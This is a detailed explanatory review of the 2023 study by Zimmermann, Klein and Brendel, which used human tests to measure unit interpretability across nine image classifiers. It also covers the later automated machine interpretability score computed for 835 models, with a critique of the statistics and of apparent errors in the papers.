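# Does Scaling Vision Models Make Their Units Easier to Interpret? The 2023 Study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel

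## The question and the human test

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture as input and outputs a label, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". It has many layers of units between the input and the output, and each unit produces a number for every picture. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what these numbers represent and how the network combines them. Much of this work starts with single units, in the hope that knowing what each one responds to will let researchers trace the larger mechanisms, or circuits, that units form together.

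Since the mid-2010s, image models have become much larger and more accurate, and they learn from much more data. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked whether the models' units have also become easier to understand. They had online workers judge units from nine models, old and new, and found no improvement with scale.

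### Units and the images that explain them

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces one response per position, and these responses form a map called a channel. In this study, a unit in a convolutional layer is one channel, and its activation for a picture is the average over the map. In other layers, a unit is a single neuron.

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually look at images that produce extreme activations. Natural exemplars are real pictures from a dataset that activate the unit most or least strongly. They are easy to collect and view, but they can be ambiguous because features often appear together in photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, the pictures that activate it most will show birds, and a viewer cannot easily tell whether it is responding to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky behind them.

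Feature visualization is meant to remove that ambiguity. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, shifts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats this thousands of times. Ideally the result contains only feathers, but the plain procedure gives noisy pictures. Its users therefore add regularizers, which are extra terms or image transformations that favour smoother or more varied results. These make the pictures nicer to look at, but it is not obvious that they make them a more accurate picture of what the unit responds to.

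Neither kind of image helps much if the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one possible cause, which they call superposition. On this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations, and the directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one feature makes others seem slightly present too, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out most of the remaining interference.

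Their smallest example has five features and a network with only two dimensions to represent them. When the features are always present, the trained network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon, so they can't each have their own axis.

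### Why scale might have helped

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had two reasons to expect that bigger models, or models trained on more data, would have clearer units. One is that models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like those of people. This may be because they rely on the same image features as people do, and people should find those features easier to recognize.

The evidence comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which showed distorted and stylized pictures to 90 people in a laboratory, ran 52 models on the same pictures, and compared the mistakes image by image. Its measure, error consistency, corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (o − e)/(1 − e), where o is the share of images that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected from their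 accuracies alone. The correction matters because two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of images, even if their errors never coincide.

The results only partly support the argument. Training on much more data brought the models' errors closer to human ones on five of 17 datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures whose texture contradicts their shape). On the other twelve, a large gap remained, and the more robust models did not err more like people. Geirhos and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did very badly on the distorted pictures after CLIP training, in which a model learns to match images with text. A CLIP-trained ResNet-50 was one of the two large-data models in the 2023 comparison. Even where a model's decisions are human-like, it is a guess that its units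 are easier to interpret, because a network could use human-like features and still spread each of them over many units.

The other reason is that a larger model has more units, so it may be able to give each feature its own unit instead of using superposition. This idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who used a definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. For properties so far seen only in polysemantic neurons, they said they hoped this would happen.

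Later theory gives some reason to doubt it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes how, as the layer in the same toy model gets wider, the number of represented features rises until every feature has a direction. So extra width can go to features that a narrower layer left out, and the directions may keep overlapping for a long time as the layer grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggests that the assumption of weak superposition may not suit large language models. The two papers cover toy models and language models, so they provide little direct evidence about image classifiers.

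Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For example, two neurons can represent two features along perpendicular directions that are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the feature directions don't overlap. Adding more units would not by itself align the feature directions with the neurons' axes.

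### Where the test came from

Researchers in Tübingen had already used the test in two studies, both on a single network, GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much feature visualizations help people predict what a unit will do. They showed participants images that explain a unit and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

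In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units, most of them chosen at random. They were right 92 percent of the time with natural exemplars, which were intended as a simple baseline, and 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations. Without explanatory images they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars.

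In a second experiment, with 80 units, 23 participants were 91 percent accurate with exemplars and 72 percent accurate with visualizations. When Borowski and colleagues showed them only a single strongly activating image as the explanation, accuracy fell to 73 percent for an exemplar and about 65 percent for a visualization, so much of the benefit comes from seeing several images and from including weakly activating ones. Experts did not do significantly better than lay participants, so later experiments could recruit from the general public.

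Defenders of feature visualization could object that natural exemplars have an unfair advantage when the photographs to judge are also natural, and that the real strength of feature visualization is in showing causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore changed the task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph, covered a square patch in a different place on each, and asked participants which copy still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's head should expect covering the head to reduce the activation more than covering the grass.

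Crowdworkers got 67 percent right with feature visualizations, 66 to 67 percent with other kinds of explanatory image, and 60 percent with none. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the patch hides the less varied part of the picture, got 63 percent right. Explanatory images raised accuracy by about seven points, compared with a rise from near chance to above 90 percent in the earlier task. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that people can match a unit's images well without knowing which part of a picture drives the unit.

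The 2021 paper also reports a rerun of the earlier test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 130 participants per condition. Participants answered correctly 84 percent of the time with exemplars and 65 percent with visualizations. The gap found in the laboratory also appeared online, which made it affordable to compare many models.

### One trial

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reused the matching task of Borowski and colleagues. A participant sees nine reference images on the left of the screen, which activate the unit least, and nine on the right, which activate it most. The references are all natural exemplars or all feature visualizations, depending on the condition. The two query images in the middle are always real photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one. The on-screen question is "Which image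 at the center matches the Right References better?" The participant answers by clicking one of three numbers beside the chosen image, which also records their confidence. A coloured frame then shows whether the answer was right.

Participants do not need to know what a unit or an activation is. The instructions do not mention colours, shapes or objects, because such hints could favour some units over others. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers for that unit, and a model's score is the average over its tested units.

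For each unit, the researchers ranked the training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, by how strongly they activated the unit. To build t trials, they set aside the top 9t images as candidate references and took the next t as queries. They split the candidates into nine groups of t, from strongest to weakest, and gave every trial one image from each group so that no trial got a better set of references than another. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

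Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel prepared 20 trials per unit this way, taking the references from the 180 most activating images and the queries from places 181 to 200. The appendix gives the number of trials used as "t=100". This is evidently a typo for 10, since only 20 trials were prepared, and ten trials with three answers each make up the 30 answers reported per unit. All the images a participant sees in this version of the test come from roughly the outermost 0.02 percent at either end of the ranking. The researchers made the task this easy on purpose, and could make it harder by drawing the queries from less extreme places.

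### Nine models and their units

The nine models allow four kinds of comparison, and several models serve in more than one.

| What varies | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Architecture: width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Architecture: type of building block | ViT-B (a vision transformer), ConvNeXt-B (a recent convolutional network) |
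| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B (about 1 million images) against Clip ResNet-50 and Clip ViT-B (400 million) |
| Adversarial robustness | ResNet-50 against Robust ResNet-50 |

The list includes the robust model because earlier work had found that training a network to withstand adversarial changes, which are tiny pixel alterations that fool a classifier, improves its feature visualizations.

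Some of these comparisons are cleaner than others. Robust ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the ordinary ResNet-50. The large-data models differ from their partners in training objective as well as data, because CLIP learns from images paired with text. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B differ in almost everything. The argument from superposition depends on the number of units available to hold a layer's features, which is not quite the same as the number of parameters. Comparing WideResNet-50 with ResNet-50 comes closest to testing the effect of having more units.

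The researchers drew 84 units from each model. For each unit, they first picked a layer at random, with equal chances for all eligible layers, and then picked a unit within it. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured later layers, which usually have more units in convolutional networks. A model's score is therefore closer to an average over its layers than to an average over its units. Eligible layers were convolution and normalization layers and the outputs of skip-connection blocks, where a layer's input is combined with its output. The researchers left out the first convolution layers because their filters can be inspected directly. They used only the final layers of each block in GoogLeNet, as in the earlier studies, and only the feedforward layers in the vision transformers, so the kind of unit tested differs somewhat between models.

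Feature visualization needed more care. Its settings had been tuned for GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the best values varied between models and sometimes between two units of the same layer. Fixed settings would have handicapped some models. They therefore set two of them separately for every unit:

- The number of steps. The procedure runs for at least 2,500 steps and stops when the gradients, averaged over a long window, no longer shrink from one window to the next.
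- The weight on diversity, a term that pushes the images for one unit to differ from each other, so that a polysemantic unit can show its several sides. Too much of it weakens the activation. The search starts at 1 and multiplies by ten until the images activate the unit less than the best real photograph does, then narrows the range in six halving steps. It keeps the largest weight that still matches or beats every photograph.

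All visualizations in the test thus activate their unit at least as strongly as any natural exemplar does, so if people do badly with them, weak activation isn't the reason.

The two vision transformers, ViT-B and Clip ViT-B, were scored only on natural exemplars because neither method of making visualizations was suitable. The ordinary procedure produced incoherent pictures. A published method for transformers produced better ones, but one of its steps adds large-scale noise to the image, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered equivalent to a random search for activating pictures. Without the noise, the results were unintelligible again.

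### Participants and the size of the experiment

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in six English-speaking countries with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. Each did practice trials and then 40 real ones, with five obvious catch trials mixed in. The pay was $2.79, based on a target of $15 an hour.

The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who

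- failed more than one of the five catch trials,
- spent under 15 seconds on the instructions,
- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500,
- chose the same position on the screen in over 90 percent of trials, or
- needed too many attempts at the practice trials (the main text allows two, the appendix three).

They also excluded repeat participants and recruited until 63 people had passed for each model and condition. They kept 76,000 of the 133,310 recorded answers.

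The number 63 comes from a power analysis, a calculation of the data needed to detect an effect of a given size. In a pilot, the first authors and other laboratory members judged units from GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50. The two models differed by 0.10 in the share of correct answers, with a standard deviation of 0.15, giving an effect size of 0.67. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel considered a difference of this size, 10 percentage points, practically relevant. To detect it with 95 percent power at a significance level of 0.01, they needed 86 units per model.

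They also wanted 30 answers per unit, and thought a worker would stay attentive for about 40 real trials. Testing 86 units would therefore have taken 86 × 30 / 40 = 64.5 participants, but 84 units need exactly 63, who give 2,520 answers in total.

A single unit's score is only a rough estimate. If 24 of 30 answers for a unit are correct, its score is 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 0.07, so its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94. Even this range is a little too narrow, because the 30 answers come from only ten sets of images, and one confusing set can make three answers wrong.

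The average over a model's units is much more precise. If the scores of 84 units have a standard deviation of 0.15, their mean has a standard error of 0.15/√84, or about 0.016. The difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.023, so the 95 percent margin for a single comparison is roughly plus or minus 4.5 points. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the correction for multiple testing has to be stricter than the planned significance level of 0.01, which allowed for five tests. A 10-point gap between two models should show up clearly in this design, but a gap of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

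## What the nine-model comparison found

Participants picked the right query image about 80 percent of the time for each of the nine models when given natural exemplars as references. Zimmermann and colleagues ordered the models by scale, from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, and found that scores did not rise with scale.

Participants would score 50 percent by guessing, so a score of 80 percent overstates how often they recognized the answer. If a participant recognizes the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 80 percent therefore corresponds to k = 0.6. A gap of 10 points between two models, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as practically relevant, corresponds to a gap of 20 points in k.

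Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared the models pair by pair with a Conover test, which replaces the units' scores with ranks and compares the average ranks of two models. The test does not require the scores to follow a bell curve, so it suits proportions, which cannot exceed 1. With 36 pairs, a few differences would probably look significant by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next smallest by 35, and so on. After the correction, most differences were not significant.

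### Three claims about the models

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude from these scores that no newer model is easier to understand than GoogLeNet, that the differences between models are too small to matter in practice, and that the newest models look harder to understand than the old ones. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The best-supported claim is that GoogLeNet is more interpretable than all eight other models, as Zimmermann and colleagues say on their project page. The standard error is about 2.3 points, so a newer model that was really 10 points better than GoogLeNet would have scored level with it only if the measured difference was off by more than four standard errors. A much smaller advantage could have gone undetected. GoogLeNet may also have scored higher because its units came from a narrower choice of layers, but the researchers did not test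 whether this matters.

The claim that no difference matters in practice is harder to establish, because a non-significant result does not mean that two models are equal. Supporting it would require showing that the gaps are reliably smaller than 10 points, which the paper does not formally test. A rough calculation partly supports the claim. For a single pair, the 95 percent margin is about 4.5 points, so two models whose averages are within five points of each other very probably do not differ by 10. For all 36 pairs at once, the margin grows to about 7 points, and only pairs within about three points of each other clearly differ by less than 10.

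The evidence for a decline in interpretability is the weakest. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B both scored below GoogLeNet, which the abstract presents as a hint of "regression", with modern models "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy". But this claim rests on two models, only one of which, ConvNeXt-B, also has scores for visualizations, and most differences in the comparison were not significant. "Sacrificing" also implies a trade-off between two goals, and a difference between averages cannot establish one. The paper itself concludes that the differences between models are too small to matter in practice, which would include any decline.

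### Size, data and everything else that changed

The paper's title is about scale, but few of the models compared differ only in size. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, but it also includes years of other design changes. If larger size made units clearer and some newer design choice made them less clear, the two effects could cancel and produce the same scores. Comparing WideResNet-50 with ResNet-50 avoids most of this problem, and Zimmermann and colleagues report no gain from width, but that is only one pair of networks. Training a single architecture at five or six sizes, on the same data and in the same way, would be a more convincing test.

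The comparison of datasets has a similar weakness, because the CLIP models differ from their partners in training objective as well as in data. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes independent evidence that the objective matters. Its researchers showed people three images, asked them to pick the odd one out, and compared the answers with the representations of many vision models. Larger models did not match human judgments better, and the differences between standard models came mainly from the training objective. The study measured agreement about whole images, so it does not bear directly on single units. Still, attributing the CLIP result, or the lack of one, to the amount of data is risky, because more data might help while the CLIP objective hurts, or the reverse.

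The largest model in the comparison has 89 million parameters. By 2023 researchers had already described a vision transformer with 22 billion, about 250 times as many, but Zimmermann and colleagues could not include it because its weights were not public. Judging by the trends in their results, they argue that testing more models would probably not change the picture drastically. This is plausible for models of similar size, but applying it to much larger ones means extrapolating from a 13-fold range, in which size varied along with architecture, to a range many times wider. Zimmermann and Brendel later tested the prediction with Klindt on 835 models, using an automated score. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they describe the earlier comparison as "a noisy average over a few units for a few models".

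The nine-model comparison shows that researchers can make image classifiers much larger and more accurate, or train them on far more data, without their units becoming noticeably easier to understand. Clearer units therefore don't come automatically with progress. The comparison doesn't show what effect size would have if everything else stayed the same.

### Accuracy, human-like decisions and depth

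The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranges from about 60 to 85 percent, while their interpretability scores vary much less. Zimmermann and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and interpretability with natural exemplars, but with visualizations, the more accurate models tended to be less interpretable.

That decline is based on only seven models, since the two vision transformers had no visualizations. GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50 did best with visualizations. GoogLeNet is the oldest of the group, and Robust ResNet-50 was adversarially trained, which usually reduces a network's accuracy somewhat, so these two may account for much of the trend. GoogLeNet also had an advantage because the researchers kept some parts of the visualization procedure that earlier work had developed on it.

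Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also ranked the models by how human-like their decisions are, using the benchmark from the 2021 study of human and machine errors. Again, the units of higher-ranked models were no easier to interpret. This counts against the argument that models with more human-like decisions should have clearer units, though a comparison of nine models could have detected only a strong relation.

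Units within a model differ much more than the models' averages do, so the researchers asked whether the units that are easier to interpret sit at a particular depth. They averaged the scores of the units tested in each layer and correlated these averages with the layer's position in the network. The table shows these correlations, as well as the correlation between the same units' scores with exemplars and with visualizations.

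| Model | Score and layer depth | Exemplar and visualization scores |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | 0.37*** |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.27* |
| Clip ResNet-50 | 0.39** | 0.11 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 | 0.46*** |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | 0.31** |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | no visualizations |
| Clip ViT-B | 0.64*** | no visualizations |

*Spearman rank correlations. One star means p < 0.05, two p < 0.01, three p < 0.001.*

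Depth predicts the score only in the two CLIP models, where later layers are easier to understand. The same architectures trained on ImageNet show much weaker correlations. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers clearer at the expense of early ones. The similar overall averages fit this idea, since gains in some layers would have to be offset by losses in others. But a rank correlation gives only the direction of a trend within one model, so it doesn't show whether later layers got better or early ones got worse. The layer averages are also noisy, because in a network with dozens of eligible layers, 84 units is only one or two per layer. Here too, the training objective changed along with the data, and learning to match images with captions may well push the last layers towards things people have words for.

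### Exemplars and visualizations

Exemplars beat visualizations in all seven models that the researchers tested with both. Borowski and colleagues had found this for GoogLeNet alone, but the result is evidently not peculiar to that network.

Visualizations of the robust ResNet-50 helped participants substantially more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those of every other model except GoogLeNet, where the difference was not significant. A robust network's visualizations should be cleaner because they tend to contain fewer adversarial patterns, which look like noise to people but strongly affect the network. The advantage of the robust ResNet-50 is the clearest effect of any design choice in the study, so the project page's claim that no design choice had a significant effect is too strong. Exemplars were still far more helpful than visualizations for the robust network's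 units.

The participants' confidence ratings are further evidence against visualizations. Confident answers were right more often than hesitant ones for almost all models when participants saw exemplars, but for two models at most when they saw visualizations. People who relied on visualizations were wrong more often than those who saw exemplars, and for most models their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

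The second column of correlations in the table shows how much a unit's score depends on the kind of explanation. In WideResNet-50, people often understood the same units from exemplars and from visualizations, but in ResNet-50 the two scores were almost unrelated. Noise lowers these correlations because each score comes from only 30 answers, but if the scores in each condition have a standard deviation of 0.15, noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation only to about 0.7. An interpretability score therefore applies to a unit and a kind of explanation together, and a unit that is hard to understand from one kind of image may be clear from the other.

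Visualizations help little, even though each one activates its unit at least as strongly as the best photograph does. Work by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), *Don't trust your eyes*, may explain why. They ran visualizations of GoogLeNet's output classes back through the network and found that, in the first two thirds of its layers, these were hardly more similar to photographs of their own class than photographs of unrelated classes were. They also proved that, if nothing else is known about a network, the images that maximize and minimize a unit's activation cannot guarantee even a correct guess about whether another image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. They recommend using visualizations to explore a network and other evidence to confirm what a unit does.

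Their experiment used output units, whereas most units in the nine-model comparison lie deeper inside the networks, so the explanation may not fully apply to them. But it does fit the results. A synthetic image can strongly activate a unit by a route through the network that real photographs seldom take, and such an image is a poor guide to which photographs will activate the unit. In research that identifies units by their visualizations, a convincing picture of, say, a dog's snout should therefore count as a hypothesis until someone has compared it with real images.

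### Less extreme query images

All the scores so far come from query images near the two ends of a unit's ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme queries on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating query from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations (medium), the 95th (hard) or the 85th (very hard). They also made the weakly activating query less extreme.

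Even the medium version's queries rank far below the easy version's. At most 200 photographs activate the unit more strongly than an easy query does, compared with over 10,000 for a query at the 99th percentile and well over 100,000 for one at the 85th.

With exemplars, accuracy fell steeply for both models when the queries came from the 99th percentile, and it fell further after that. With visualizations, which the researchers tried only on ResNet-50, accuracy dropped almost to chance in the one harder version they ran. The paper calls this version medium in the text but hard in the figure legend.

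Nearly all units became harder to judge as the queries became less extreme. Some units that people judged very well from extreme images became hard to judge from moderate ones. By mistake, the researchers tested only 63 of the experiment's 80 units at every level of difficulty. Accuracy declined in much the same way when they analyzed only those 63, so the mistake does not explain the result.

The harder versions could be unfair if a unit responds very strongly to one feature and moderately to another. Because the references come from the very top of the ranking, they would show only the first feature, while the query images contained the second, and looking more carefully would not help. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that such a unit's distribution of activations should have a separate peak for each kind of behaviour. They plotted the distributions and found a single peak that tapers off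 smoothly, so they infer that the harder queries belong to the same regime as the easy ones.

This reply has two weaknesses. The plots cover 15 units from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the difficulty experiment. More importantly, a polysemantic unit could easily have a smooth distribution with one peak. Most photographs contain none of the features that a given unit responds to, so their activations cluster around a low value and form the peak. A feature present in one or two percent of the photographs would only slightly thicken the tail, particularly if its strength varies from picture to picture.

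Accuracy would also fall because the query images are harder to tell apart. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, a photograph at the 85th percentile may show only something vaguely like one, and even a person who knew exactly what the unit responds to would sometimes choose wrongly. Without knowing how well such a person would do, one cannot tell how much of the fall comes from poor understanding and how much from the harder images.

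Whatever its causes, the result limits what a high score on the easy task can mean. Such a score shows that a unit's most activating photographs share a visible feature that its least activating ones lack, and that people can spot it. That is informative because a unit whose top images looked like a random assortment would score about 50 percent. But participants can succeed without knowing which feature the unit responds to, since matching birds with birds gives the right answer whether or not the unit responds to feathers. Success on extreme images also doesn't mean that people could predict the unit's response to ordinary photographs, which make up nearly all of what the network processes. Even the very hard version of the task leaves out the middle 70 percent of photographs when they are ranked by how strongly they activate the unit.

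*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares leading vision models using more demanding tasks, which test whether people can predict where in a new image a feature will respond and whether they can describe the feature accurately. The 2023 study tested only two of its nine models on the harder versions of its task, so nobody knows whether models that score alike on extreme images would also score alike on moderate ones.

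## The IMI dataset and the automated score built on it

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel spent about $12,000, mostly on crowdworkers' pay, to test 767 units. They estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, their smallest model, would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Anyone building a more interpretable network would have to pay for such a test again after every design change. The researchers therefore published their data so that others could try to predict people's scores by computer.

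### What IMI contains

The dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), holds more than 130,000 answers, each with the participant's choice, confidence rating and reaction time. It also includes the query and reference images for all 767 units. The main part is the 76,000 answers that passed every quality check. The other 57,310 are in a separate file, which Zimmermann and colleagues offer for development and debugging. Of these, 10,570 were rejected only because the person had taken part before, so they may have been given as carefully as the accepted ones. The version released in July 2023, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), has over 120,000 answers, of which more than 69,000 passed.

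IMI has no fixed split between units for fitting a predictor and units for testing it, because the right split depends on the predictor's purpose. For example, a predictor meant for new models needs to be tested on models that were not used to fit it.

### Predicting a unit's score

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made the first two attempts, using only the pattern of a unit's activations. One idea was that a feature is easier to spot if the unit responds to it at one place in the picture rather than all over. They measured the local contrast of each unit's activation maps and compared it with the unit's interpretability score. The rank correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the models, so local contrast is a poor predictor of interpretability.

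The other idea was that rarely active units probably respond to something specific, which people should find easier to recognize. They measured this sparseness both as the share of positions in a unit's maps with no positive activation and as the share of pictures that produce none anywhere in the map. Neither measure had a meaningful relation to the score. The distribution of a unit's activity is apparently of little use for predicting whether people will understand the unit, and a useful predictor probably has to use the pictures themselves.

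Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, did this by replacing the participant with a measure of image similarity. Their program finds the closest match for each query image among the nine most activating reference images, then picks the query with the better match. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which feeds two images through an image classifier and compares the resulting feature maps.

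They then checked whether the program and the IMI participants chose the same images. Agreement, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), reached 0.71 in early layers of ResNet-50 but was weaker in later layers. LPIPS captures visual structure such as texture, while later layers often respond to kinds of object, which can look quite different between photographs.

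The program's accuracy was often close to 100 percent, which made it hard to distinguish between units. Klindt and colleagues therefore based most of their analysis on a simpler index, the average similarity among the five images that activate a unit most. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they compared the 256 units with 256 directions found by k-means, an algorithm that groups similar patterns of activation. The directions had a higher index than the units. Some of this advantage may come from the method itself, since pictures that produce similar activations in an early layer tend to look alike, which raises the index.

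### How the machine interpretability score works

The machine interpretability score (MIS), which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel presented at NeurIPS 2024, also replaces the participant with a similarity measure, in this case DreamSim. DreamSim represents each image by the outputs of several large vision models, fine-tuned to match people's judgments of which images look alike. The similarity f of two images is the cosine of the angle between their representations.

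As in the human test, each trial has a strongly activating query q⁺, a weakly activating query q⁻, nine strongly activating references E⁺ and nine weakly activating references E⁻. The calculation has five steps.

1. Compare a query with a set of references by averaging its nine similarities: s(q, E) = mean of f(q, e) over all e in E.
2. For each query, work out how much better it matches the strong references than the weak ones: Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) and Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻).
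3. Subtract the two results: D = Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. If D is positive, the similarities favour the right answer.
4. Turn D into a probability of answering correctly: p = σ(αD), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large x.
5. Average p over 20 trials with different images. The result is the unit's MIS.

The constant α sets how quickly the probability rises as D increases. Zimmermann and colleagues used a random 5 percent of the units in IMI to choose a value that would make the scores cover roughly the same range as the human ones, and they report α = 0.16. This value cannot be right for the formula as printed. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so D cannot exceed 4 and the probability cannot exceed σ(0.16 × 4), or about 0.65, yet the reported scores are often near 0.9. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale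 Without Humans* by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, has the same formula and value.

The reported scores would make sense if the calculation divided D by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.45 to the strong references and 0.25 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.25 and 0.35. Then Δ⁺ = 0.20, Δ⁻ = −0.10 and D = 0.30. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.875 and a probability of 0.87, while multiplying gives 0.048 and a probability of 0.51. Division is only a guess based on the size of the scores. The choice has little effect on how units or models rank, because a larger D means a higher probability either way.

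If every representation is scaled to length 1, the cosine of two images is their dot product, and D becomes (q⁺ − q⁻) · (m⁺ − m⁻), where m⁺ and m⁻ are the averages of the strong and weak references. D is large when the two queries differ in the same way as the two groups of references.

Averaging shrinks D for polysemantic units. If half of a unit's strong references show dogs and half show cars, a query with a dog resembles only half of them. Under the closest-match rule of Klindt and colleagues, one reference image of a similar dog is enough. A human participant can use either strategy, and could do well on such a unit by noticing the dogs.

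### How well it matches people

Across the models in IMI, the average MIS has a correlation of 0.98 with the average human score. The figure comes from 14 experimental conditions, because two of the nine models appear in several versions of the test. The additional versions presumably use less extreme query images, since the human averages in the plot range from about 0.6 to 0.9, while all nine models scored about 0.8 on the easy version. The correlation is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a measure can achieve a high one largely by reflecting how hard each version of the test is. Zimmermann and colleagues also found strong correlations with these averages for LPIPS and DISTS, two older similarity measures.

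Comparing individual units is more demanding, and the correlation was about 0.50 with LPIPS, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.80 with DreamSim. Even a perfect predictor could not reach 1, because the human scores are noisy. A simulation of 30 random answers per unit, with the unit's measured score as the probability of a correct answer, put the limit at 0.82. Most of the remaining disagreement between DreamSim and the participants could therefore be due to chance. This also makes it hard to use IMI to test whether a future measure is better than DreamSim without collecting more answers per unit.

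To test the MIS on units that nobody had tested yet, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel computed it for the remaining units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and chose the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring in each. The high group's MIS averaged 0.99 in both models, and the low group's averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. In the usual test, 236 Mechanical Turk workers then judged these units. They did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with randomly chosen units in between, and their scores were close to the predicted ones.

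The correlation among the new units was 0.85, though leaving out all the middling units makes a high value easier to reach. The successful predictions are better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers made them before any person had seen the units. However, both networks were already in IMI, and more than 800 of the models the researchers later scored have no human answers to compare the scores with.

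### 835 models

Computing the MIS for every unit of a model takes less than an hour on average on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units from 835 models, leaving out each model's first and last layers and any units whose activation never changes. Nearly all the models come from timm, a public library of image models, and all finished their training on ImageNet. The researchers estimate that having people score the same units would cost over a billion dollars. Their earlier estimate for GoogLeNet, about $3.60 per unit, would put the total closer to $250 million, still far too expensive.

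The models' averages lie between about 0.80 and 0.91. GoogLeNet has the highest, as it did in the human comparison. The automated comparison includes nearly all its layers, so the narrower choice of layers in the human comparison probably does not explain its first place there. The best and worst of the 835 models differ by about 11 points, barely more than the 10 points that the researchers had earlier set as the threshold for practical relevance, so most pairs differ by less than the threshold.

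Most of the difference between models comes from their worst units. The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every model, but the lowest scores vary much more. In the models with the widest spread, the scores form two clusters. One is similar to that of other models, and the other is only slightly above 0.5 and contains units whose top images have almost nothing visible in common. Zimmermann and colleagues show examples of such units from ResMLP and gMixer, two designs that process image patches without convolutions or attention. A group of hard-to-interpret units can therefore lower a model's average even if its other units are as easy to interpret as those in other models.

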